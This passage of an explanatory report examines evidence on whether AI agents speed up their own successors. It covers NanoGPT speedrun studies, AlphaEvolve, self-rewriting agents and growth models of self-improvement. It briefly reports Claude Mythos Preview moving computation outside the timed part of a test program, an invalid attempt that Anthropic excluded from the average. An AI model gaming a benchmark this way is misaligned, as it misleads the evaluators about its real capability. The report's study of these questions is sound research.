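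Not all of the speedup was useful either. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and would accept about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas produced only about 50% of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's. Counting only those ideas, the speedups were about 0.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.9% for Opus 4.8, worth $1,250 and $2,250 of human labour.

GPT-5.5's best idea was a faster way of loading training data, which it found by measuring how long each part of a step took. The maintainer rejected another of its changes, which stopped updating part of the model once the error was within 0.001 of the target. That change saves time in this contest, but it is so specific to the contest's target that it probably wouldn't help anywhere else. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

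METR thinks a more efficient set-up would cut the agents' costs considerably but probably not increase the largest speedup they could find. The study leaves out people working with AI help, who may do better than people or agents alone. The starting code already contained some improvements by agents, including Station's, so other agents had less to find.

Starting from older code would avoid that problem, but agents could then reuse improvements from later records instead of finding their own. When METR ran agents from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records, so METR left those runs out of its main results. The models showed no knowledge of the records after number 78, so their gains from that point were probably real discoveries.

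### Eighteen models on the optimizer track

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) is a larger experiment, with 153 runs of 18 models. It uses a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, where most improvements come from changes to the optimizer. The agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. Each run had eight H200s and no internet access.

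To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times on random seeds it couldn't change. The average error had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that luck alone would produce only about once in a thousand attempts. For most models, Prime Intellect launched at least three runs and, after about 24 hours, continued only the most promising one.

The table is based on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists each model's best result. The table shows how many steps six of these models saved, out of the 690 between the baseline and the human record.

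| Model | Saved in the first 24 hours | Saved later | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 195 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 0 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and about 37 a day after that. The gains clearly got harder to find, but the later days together saved as many steps as the first. Prime Intellect chose which runs to continue based on their first-day results, which somewhat inflates those results and makes the slowdown look sharper than it was.

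Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. The 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point therefore means little, but the 224-step gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to attribute to chance.

None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and nearly all of them found the same good ideas. The better models experimented more carefully. They tested borderline results on several seeds, while weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run. They also returned to failed ideas after changing something else. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

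The apple-picking model treats each improvement as separate, so it doesn't allow for such combinations. In Prime Intellect's runs, finding one improvement could make others possible, and the same agent could find some of these new improvements. This may help explain why the best runs slowed down without stalling.

Prime Intellect's results make agents look much more capable than METR's do, partly because its agents started from code with more room for improvement. Opus 4.8, which took part in both experiments, cut the number of steps by 8.3% from Prime Intellect's baseline but cut training time by only 1.5% from METR's starting point, record 78. The comparison is rough because steps and training time are different measures. Prime Intellect's agents may also have known some of the winning methods from their training data, even though they had no internet access.

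A third test supports METR's lower estimate of what agents can add to recent human work. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test from the company Intology that gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

### Why slow code allows large multiples

A 1.5% speedup isn't directly comparable to the 52-fold average that Claude Mythos Preview reached in Anthropic's training-code test, because that test starts from much slower code. Suppose an agent writes a program that runs in one second. The speedup is 52-fold if the original took 52 seconds, but only 1.5% if skilled people had already cut the time to 1.015 seconds.

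An optimization can produce a very large speedup without any new idea. Cunningham and Shetty give the example of an agent that sped up code on the AlgoTune benchmark 142-fold by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard mathematics library.

Anthropic warns against treating its test result as a real-world training speedup, and recommends using it to compare models with one another and with people. A skilled person reaches a 4× speedup on the test in four to eight hours. Within a year, Claude models went from below that level to far above it. Anthropic excluded invalid attempts from the average, including one in which Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program.

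The proportional gains between models have become smaller. The average speedup rose from 3× with Opus 4 to 16.5× with Opus 4.5, 34× with Opus 4.6 and 52× with Mythos Preview. Anthropic later measured 70× for Claude Mythos 5 and 69× for Opus 5. This may mean that the code has fewer optimizations left to find, but the gains may also be smaller because Anthropic has released models at shorter intervals.

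In July 2026, Anthropic added a harder version that starts from code somebody has already optimized. The average speedup was 8.4× for Mythos 5 and 14.2× for Opus 5. The company doesn't say how well optimized the new starting code is, but it must still have been far slower than necessary. Code that has been through two years of public competition, like NanoGPT's, has much less room for speedups.

The human cost of a 1% gain depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic also has a kernel-writing test, for which it equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. A 4-fold speedup is equivalent to 138 successive 1% cuts in running time, so at METR's rate of $150 an hour, each cut costs about $1. The table applies the same calculation to both of Anthropic's tests and adds METR's figures for NanoGPT.

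| Task and stage | Human cost of a 1% gain |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's kernel test, up to 4× | $1 |
| Anthropic's kernel test, from 4× to 200× | $3 |
| Anthropic's kernel test, from 200× to 300× | $119 |
| Anthropic's training-code test, up to 4× | $4 to $9 |
| NanoGPT, early records | $200 |
| NanoGPT, since January 2025 | $2,500 |

In the kernel test, the effort needed for a 1% gain rises more than a hundredfold within one working week. The early NanoGPT records took little effort partly because contestants imported ideas that others had spent years developing, work that METR's estimate doesn't include. Even so, the table suggests that a 50-fold speedup of slow code can take less skill than a 1% speedup of code that experts have worked on for two years.

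### What could keep the gains coming

Newer models can find improvements that older ones missed. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvement, while Opus 4.8 found one of 1.5%. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 started from the same baseline, and Fable 5 saved two and a half times as many steps in 24 hours. So when one generation of agents stops finding improvements, that is only weak evidence that the next generation will find none.

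But a feedback loop also requires the agents' own discoveries to be what enables the next generation of models to find further gains. Newer models also improve for other reasons, including more compute, better data and human research. If a 1.5% efficiency gain carried over to a frontier model, it would add about 0.1 ECI points, or two and a half days of progress at the frontier's recent pace. An improvement that small is very unlikely to help the next model find a gain larger than 1.5%. Agents work on many other parts of AI development, so their combined contribution could be much larger, but the speedrun can't measure it.

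Human discoveries can also create new easy gains, which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge their model leaves out. In November 2024, for example, a contestant made training 8% faster by borrowing a pattern of connections between layers from a 2015 computer vision model, and later records built on that change. New chips and model architectures also give agents new code to optimize. This kind of progress can continue for a long time, but it isn't self-sustaining if the agents stall whenever people stop supplying new ideas.

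The most direct evidence against diminishing returns is that the human effort needed for each 1% improvement on NanoGPT has stayed roughly steady since January 2025, even as contestants cut the training time from about three minutes to one and a half. The two contestants METR interviewed said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that improvements in their tools and intuition roughly made up for it.

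METR calls this conclusion very weak because it depends largely on a language model's guesses about how long people worked. For the six records with interview data, those guesses poorly matched the contestants' estimates. For one, the model estimated about 7 hours and the contestant reported 40. Contestants may also have had more help from AI tools over time, in which case the problems could have become harder without taking more human time.

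If the research effort needed for a given improvement stays constant, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement for as long as the extra effort continues. An agent that adds to the effort would also raise that rate. But METR doubts that the effort needed would stay constant over a wider range, and in the same contest it had already risen about twelvefold once the easily imported ideas ran out.

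## Checking whether an AI system speeds up its own successor

A discovery contributes to a feedback loop only if it makes the system that found it, or that system's successor, better at making further discoveries. For a discovery in training code, this takes four steps, and outsiders can check each one separately.

1. **The developer adopts the discovery.** A good benchmark result doesn't count. The developer should state that the change is in production and report measurements from there, as Google did for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule.
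2. **The discovery speeds up training of the model behind the discovery system.** Faster training of some other model may be valuable, but it doesn't feed back. The developer should name the model and give the saving as a share of its total training time.
3. **The new model goes into the discovery system.** Version numbers before and after the change are enough to show this.
4. **The system then finds more, or finds it sooner.** The old and new versions need to work on the same fresh problems, from the same starting code, with the same money and time.

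*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls success at the last step a "positive recursive gain", meaning that a successor an AI system helped create makes a comparable improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same work. It reserves "recursive improvement" for gains that continue across generations while the evaluator and the way of counting work stay the same. A developer that gives each new version more chips can't claim this, because the extra chips might explain the extra discoveries.

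Even if the new version beats the old one in a fair comparison, that doesn't show that the AI's discovery caused the improvement, because a new model usually also has better data and methods that people invented. The clearest test is to train the successor twice, once with the discovery and once without it, but no developer is likely to pay for that at full scale. Outsiders can still estimate how large the effect should be.

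### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs it has tried. It prompts Gemini models to modify some of the best ones, scores the new programs automatically and adds them to the database. A search improves the database without changing the models, which can improve only through the longer loop of Gemini's training.

| Step | What Google has published |
|---|---|
| Adoption | The kernel rule is in production |
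| Faster training of the underlying model | 1% less training time for Gemini, version not named |
| New model in AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro in 2025, only "Gemini" in the 2026 posts |
| More or quicker discoveries | No comparison between versions of AlphaEvolve |

Google has probably switched AlphaEvolve to newer models, because the system works with any language model and there is little reason to keep old ones. But Google hasn't said whether AlphaEvolve now uses a model that was trained with AlphaEvolve's own kernel rule.

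The 2026 posts report quick new discoveries. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a computer keeps in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. But this compares AlphaEvolve with people, and the last step requires a comparison with an earlier AlphaEvolve. The 2025 white paper already described kernel work shrinking from months to days, so the new result isn't clear evidence that AlphaEvolve has improved. Google also hasn't reported any further cut in Gemini's training time since the original 1%.

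### How much the underlying model matters

The loop also needs AlphaEvolve to get better when its model does. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system one at a time. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, replacing the usual mix of large and small models with a single small one made the results clearly worse. Removing the database of earlier programs also made them worse, as did removing background information from the prompts.

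The white paper concludes that AlphaEvolve performs "increasingly better" as its language model improves. This is plausible, but the published test covers one task and compares only two settings, a small model and a mix that includes a much larger one, and the results appear only as curves. The gap between those settings is also far wider than a 1% saving could produce.

A stronger hint comes from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. FunSearch used small models and did not benefit from larger ones, so better models could not have helped it find better optimizations for their successors. It also needed millions of model outputs per problem, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Some of that difference may come from AlphaEvolve's richer prompts and its ability to edit whole files, rather than from better models.

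Other results suggest that the search method matters at least as much as the model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Some of these problems may leave so little room for improvement that a better model would make little measurable difference. But if good search methods can make up for weaker models, a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve less than the loop requires.

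The formula of Cunningham and colleagues implies that using the 1% saving for a larger training run would raise effective AI labour by only about 1% to 2%. If AlphaEvolve's discoveries grow in proportion, its next saving would be 1.01% or 1.02% instead of 1%. Comparing two versions of AlphaEvolve could not detect that difference, so AlphaEvolve may already be improving its successor by too little to measure.

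Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback takes months. They also propose a more direct route, training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones. This could teach the new models to reach in one attempt what now takes a long search, and it might well matter more than a faster kernel. There is no mention in the 2026 posts of whether Google has done this.

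### Agents that rewrite their own code

Smaller loops are easier to study because they don't involve training a new model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite the code around a fixed model. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

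The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules for running the archive stay the same throughout.

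After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

The most useful part of Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a control in which the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never improved their successors. The control gained at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the full system's improved agents were better at improving agents. Google has not published this kind of evidence of the last step for AlphaEvolve.

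Making several attempts at each problem uses more computing, so part of the gain may not count under a rule that holds work constant. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores better on coding benchmarks is better at changing itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, instead guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, a choice that only makes sense if an agent's own score can be misleading.

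Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agent, but they expect the fixed model to limit further gains. Their tests with other models show that the gains from better code and from a better model depend on each other. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the problems, no more than with the older model, but the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A developer that puts a better model into an unchanged system may therefore see little benefit until a person or an agent rewrites the code around it.

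According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a more recent system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. But repeated improvement remains hard. *CoEvoBench* (2026) tested language models as developers of agent systems on five benchmarks. In the runs that improved at all, the first new version typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain. Later versions added little, even though the models had feedback to learn from. In the longer runs, new records were less than half as frequent in the second half as in the first.

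### Models that learn during a search

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which never changes its model, TTT-Discover, the method behind the AlphaFold kernel that beat the best human versions, trains its model as it works on a problem. It has an open OpenAI model write 512 solutions, trains the model on the results, and repeats this 50 times (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*). A run costs about $500.

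Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to do well on average, which is the wrong goal here. If the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, an attempt that takes 1,900 is a discovery, but it earns almost the same reward as one that equals the record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore give much more weight to the best attempts. They also start many attempts from earlier good solutions, as AlphaEvolve does, so we can't attribute all of the improvement over the 50 rounds to the training.

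On Nvidia's A100, the final kernel took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On the newer H100, it took 1,161, compared with 1,371. People may have put less effort into the older chip, which would explain why the kernel's lead was so much larger there.

The model goes through this loop 50 times in one run, but the training is meant only to solve one problem, so the next problem starts again from the original model. To carry improvements over from one problem to the next, a developer would have to combine what the model learns in many such runs into one model without losing its other abilities.

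The number of useful rounds also depends on the task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied a simpler form of such training to programs that a computer scores by running them. Results were best after one or two rounds and then got worse. The paper's explanation is that these tasks give useful feedback on most attempts, so the model quickly learns what it can, while a search for a rare record may need many more rounds.

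### Circuits in chips that later train AI

The loop through hardware is the slowest. In a full cycle, AlphaEvolve designs a circuit, Google builds it into a TPU, the TPU trains a new Gemini model, and that model helps AlphaEvolve design the next circuit. In 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. But Google has published no gain in speed or power from the circuits and no example of a completed loop, so there are no published results yet to show whether gains from this loop would level off.

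### Why cycle time matters

A developer can deploy a new kernel within days, but a new model takes months to train and test. According to the white paper, designing a chip often takes years. The next table uses illustrative cycle lengths to show the total gain over a year from the same gain per round, assuming gains multiply.

| Length of one round | Rounds per year | Yearly growth at 1% per round | Yearly growth at 10% per round |
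|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 1.68× | 142× |
| Six months | 2 | 1.02× | 1.21× |
| Two years | 0.5 | 1.005× | 1.05× |

The weekly row is the least realistic because faster cycles reach the hardware's limit sooner. A developer that started at an MFU of 40% and cut training time by 1% every week would reach that limit in about 21 months.

For most kernels, the full cycle also takes longer than a week. A faster training kernel produces savings within days, but it improves the agent that found it only through the next model. Suppose kernel work takes three months and training and releasing a model takes another six. The loop then runs 1.3 times a year. If an agent does the kernel work in a week, the loop runs 1.9 times a year, and instant kernel work would raise that only to 2. Amdahl's law applies to time in the loop as it does to time in the training run, so a much faster loop requires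 shorter model training and testing.

Kernels that make inference more efficient are an exception. They let developers run more agents without waiting for a new model, so that feedback loop can complete in days.

### A model with difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines cycle time with the other conditions in one model. Capability, x, measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. Its growth depends on three factors:

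rate of progress = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is the baseline pace set by people, money and chips, and f(x) falls as further progress gets harder. Φ is how much AI helps research, which depends on how capable AI was one cycle earlier.

Now suppose AI becomes slightly more capable than it would have been. After a delay, this raises research productivity, but it also moves research on to harder problems. The extra capability grows over time if the first effect is larger, which happens when the following ratio is above 1:

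R = χ × a / σ

- **a** is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much an increase in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** is the share of that benefit that reaches the successor. It falls if people can't review the agents' work fast enough or if good ideas never make it into a training run.
- **σ** is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

In one scenario, Burtsev fixes a at 3, and capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. The table shows the values his formulas imply as capability rises.

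| Capability | Share passed on (χ) | Difficulty (σ) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

R passes 1 because more of the agents' work gets through, not because the feedback itself is stronger. It falls again as the remaining problems get harder. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another episode. In the model, even this brief, weak episode lets AI reach broad competence after 13 years instead of 24. In another scenario, R never gets near 1, but AI still reaches broad competence almost three years early.

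R does not depend on the baseline pace r, because adding chips and researchers speeds up progress and the exhaustion of easier problems equally. A developer can therefore progress very fast with R below 1 or slowly with R above 1, and a graph of benchmark scores doesn't show which case applies.

R doesn't include the delay either, but the delay limits how fast an extra gain can grow. However much a developer spends on research, the gain multiplies by at most R per cycle. If R is 1.2, the gain grows at most 1.44-fold a year with a six-month cycle and at most 1.10-fold a year with a two-year cycle.

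Burtsev chose the numbers to show different kinds of behaviour, and he says that no direct estimates exist for the feedback strength or for how quickly difficulty rises, so the years in his scenarios are not forecasts. The model is more useful as a guide to what developers should measure. For AlphaEvolve, Google has shown that some discoveries are adopted and that the cycle takes months, but the strength of the feedback is unknown. The speedrun results give only a rough idea of how fast difficulty rises in one small contest.

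### Loops that run through several developers

An improvement can also return to its developer through another company. Suppose two developers each have an R of 0.6, so an improvement dies out if its developer keeps it private, but each improvement at one developer also causes a gain of 0.5 at the other.

| Round | Gain at developer A | Gain at developer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
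| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The total grows by 10% per round, although neither developer could sustain growth alone. This works because A can still use an idea after B adopts it. Burtsev proves that, for any number of developers, the field amplifies its own progress if a table of how strongly each one's improvements help every other has a largest eigenvalue above 1. In this example, it is 1.1.

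In his simulations, three developers that share freely reach broad AI competence in 9.8 years, compared with 10.4 years for three secretive ones, even though the sharing group puts 20% less effort into research. He chose the strength of the sharing himself, so the result shows what could happen, not how much openness matters today.

Some channels for sharing improvements already exist. Muon went from a hobby contest into Kimi K2, FlashAttention's code is public, and since July 2026 any company can rent AlphaEvolve from Google. A test that covers only Google could therefore miss gains that AlphaEvolve produces elsewhere and that later help Gemini. But sharing helps less than the example assumes if developers keep their best methods secret or would soon have found the same improvements themselves. The agents in Prime Intellect's experiment nearly all found the same good ideas, so sharing those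 ideas would not have helped them.

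## Adding up the feedback: the condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler model than Burtsev's, with no delay between cycles, and take most of their numbers from data, whereas Burtsev had to choose his own. They find that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. One of their three inputs comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff rated their own productivity, which is a reason to check how easily the result changes.

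### Research effort against harder problems

The underlying growth model comes from a 1995 article by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

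Suppose both exponents are 0.6. Doubling research effort then makes progress 52% faster, and doubling efficiency makes it 34% slower. If effort and efficiency double together, the two effects cancel, so a developer can keep tripling efficiency every year only by tripling research effort every year. With other exponents, steady progress settles at:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Economists call λ/β the return to research. A return of 2 means that each doubling of effort eventually brings two doublings of efficiency.

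Progress in this version can't accelerate by itself if β is above zero, because past discoveries only make later ones harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of traditional industries, software and AI algorithms all suggest that β is above zero. Acceleration therefore needs another source of feedback.

### Letting AI join the research

That feedback can come through capability, because a better model does more research with the same staff and chips. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by m% in this way. R then contains a factor of A^m, and the growth rate becomes:

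growth rate of A = θ × (outside inputs)^λ × A^(λm − β)

With outside inputs held constant, progress speeds up as A rises if λm is larger than β, or (λ/β) × m > 1. Two elasticities multiply to give m, so the full condition is:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The left side is the strength of the loop. All research inputs enter through R, so Cunningham and colleagues can use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. The prediction fails if AI systems run out of improvements sooner than people do, as in the apple-picking model.

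As long as outside inputs grow at a steady rate, a feedback loop whose strength is below the threshold eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − strength). For example, a strength of 0.5 doubles the growth rate.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They calculate growth in effort by averaging the growth of staff and compute, weighted by spending, and take each to have grown about threefold a year.

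This leaves out the recent growth in research agents, but even OpenAI's 100-fold increase might change the result only slightly. If agents went from 0.05% to 5% of research spending in those six months, that would add about 5% to research effort and lower the return from 1 to about 0.9.

To estimate how much capability rises with efficiency, the paper uses the slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The remaining input, how much research effort rises with capability, is unknown. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, to pass the threshold. That is roughly 15% more research effort for each additional ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

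Cunningham and colleagues then estimate what the response has been. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. If research effort quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point:

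strength of the loop = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56

At 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, a 16-point improvement is equivalent to about 12 times as much effective compute. With a return of 1, research effort would have had to grow twelvefold to reach the threshold, but even the self-reported increase is only fourfold.

### How far the answer moves

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time and keeps the rest.

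| Change to the calibration | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift applies to a third of research inputs | 0.19 |
| Capability rises by 3.5 points instead of 6.5 | 0.30 |
| Tenfold efficiency growth, uplift on a third of inputs | 0.39 |

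Only Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold efficiency growth puts the feedback loop above 1. His estimate includes post-training and more recent years, when research effort may also have grown faster, so dividing it by threefold growth in effort could overstate the return.

The response of research effort is the least well-supported input. In METR's note on the paper, two of its authors call this the most uncertain relationship and the calibration "very loose". Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

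Research also needs experiments, so an uplift in people's work raises total research effort by a smaller factor. If staff account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. This adjustment reduces the loop to 0.19 in the table.

A second way to estimate the response uses γ, the weight of agents' quality relative to their number. Cunningham and colleagues show that if developers divide their budgets efficiently, the response equals γ times agents' share of research spending. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3 and a 10% share, the loop's strength is only 0.10 to 0.20.

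This method is hard to reconcile with the survey. To produce 9% more effort per point, agents would have to account for 29% to 58% of research spending. Either Anthropic's staff overrate the benefit, developers spend too little on agents, or γ is higher than the old data suggest. At a γ of 0.15, even a developer that spent its whole research budget on agents would fall just short of the threshold.

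The figure of 6.5 is better supported, although the earlier comparison of Llama models gave only 3.5 and the slope may differ for methods that work best in large runs. Choosing ECI as the measure makes less difference than it seems, because measuring capability in smaller units would raise the response of capability and lower the response of effort by the same factor.

### Checking the return to research

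Dividing one growth rate by another gives the exact return only when progress has settled at a steady pace. Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, an open-source chess program, to show how inaccurate this estimate can otherwise be. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew 23%, which suggests a return of about 2.4. A statistical model fitted to the detailed record gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Part of the difficulty is that a switch to neural networks in 2020 caused a sudden jump in efficiency.

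An error of the same size and direction in the AI calibration would reduce the loop to about 0.19. But other kinds of software have higher estimated returns than chess.

| Field | Estimated return | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

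Linear programming finds the best solution under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be true. Using the return for computer vision in the main calibration would raise the feedback loop's value to 0.81.

The ranges are wide because each estimate uses a single figure for how much the field improved over several years. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting paper authors. For the two AI fields, that count leaves out the growth in experiment compute, so the estimated return is probably too high.

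More data doesn't always solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues estimated a return of about 0.25 for the US economy from annual figures for 1948 to 2014. But research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the data couldn't rule out that the chosen measure of effort had no effect on productivity.

### What happens to a 1% gain

The model can also show how long an optimization keeps a developer ahead. Suppose an AI system discovers a training method that raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. The developer is now 1% ahead of where it would have been, but the next improvements are slightly harder to find. Without the discovery it would have found easier improvements in the meantime, so the lead shrinks. AI feedback slows this down, because the better model also helps with research. For a small lead, the rate is:

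yearly rate at which the lead shrinks = β × (1 − strength of the loop) × growth rate of A

Tripling every year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. With a return of 1 and an exponent of 0.6 on research effort, β is 0.6. The lead then shrinks at a rate of 0.66 a year without AI feedback and 0.29 a year with a feedback loop of 0.56.

| Strength of the loop | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Half the lead is gone after |
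|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52% | 0.27% | 0.04% | About 1 year |
| 0.56 | 0.75% | 0.56% | 0.24% | 2.4 years |
| 0.9 | 0.94% | 0.88% | 0.72% | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | Never |
| 1.3 | 1.22% | 1.49% | 2.69% | The lead grows |

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the exponent of 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but they know of no good evidence for it. With an exponent of 0.3 and the same return, the times in the last column would double. The table also assumes that efficiency triples every year. If feedback raised that pace, a lead below the threshold would fade sooner, because the developer would reach harder problems sooner.

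If outside inputs stay constant, a discovery that gives a 1% gain moves the developer forward by the time it would otherwise have needed to make that gain, which is about three days if progress is threefold a year. Every later model then arrives about three days earlier, even in an accelerating loop. Three days of progress amounts to a smaller and smaller gain below the threshold, because progress slows down, and a larger and larger one above it.

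Kernels work differently in this model because a faster kernel provides more compute without using up ideas for better training methods. With a loop of 0.56, a permanent 1% gain in compute eventually raises effective compute by about 2.3%. But engineers have to preserve the saving on new chips, and the lead lasts only until they would have written an equally fast kernel without AI.

### If AI did all the research

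The calibration describes AI systems that help people. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) instead ask what would happen if AI could do all of a company's AI research. The company could then run far more automated researchers than it has human ones, and better software would let it run even more of them on the same chips.

In the simplest version, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, and progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. Eth and Davidson compare past software progress with the growth in human researchers and find that software probably improved faster than effort grew, so progress could accelerate. They expect a fixed supply of compute and the months needed to train each model to slow the process. More efficient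 algorithms might reduce both obstacles by making experiments and training runs faster.

Davidson and Houlden put numbers on this scenario. They start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
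| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't develop methods for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment changes the return by more than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so a slightly different judgement at any step could reverse the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, because 58% of their assumed distribution lies above 1.

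A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. The criticism is fair, although Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn about "garbage in, garbage out".

### A large speedup without a runaway loop

Full automation could make progress much faster even if the return is below 1. Davidson and Houlden treat this initial jump in speed separately from whether progress then keeps accelerating.

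Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In their formula, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast. The higher thinking speed has a larger effect, a factor of 5.5, because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate work as 30 separate ones might. Together they make progress 15 times as fast. Other methods, mostly surveys of researchers, gave speed-ups between 5 and 28 for AI of roughly this level. They chose a cautious median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

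After the jump, the time for each doubling of software changes according to this rule:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

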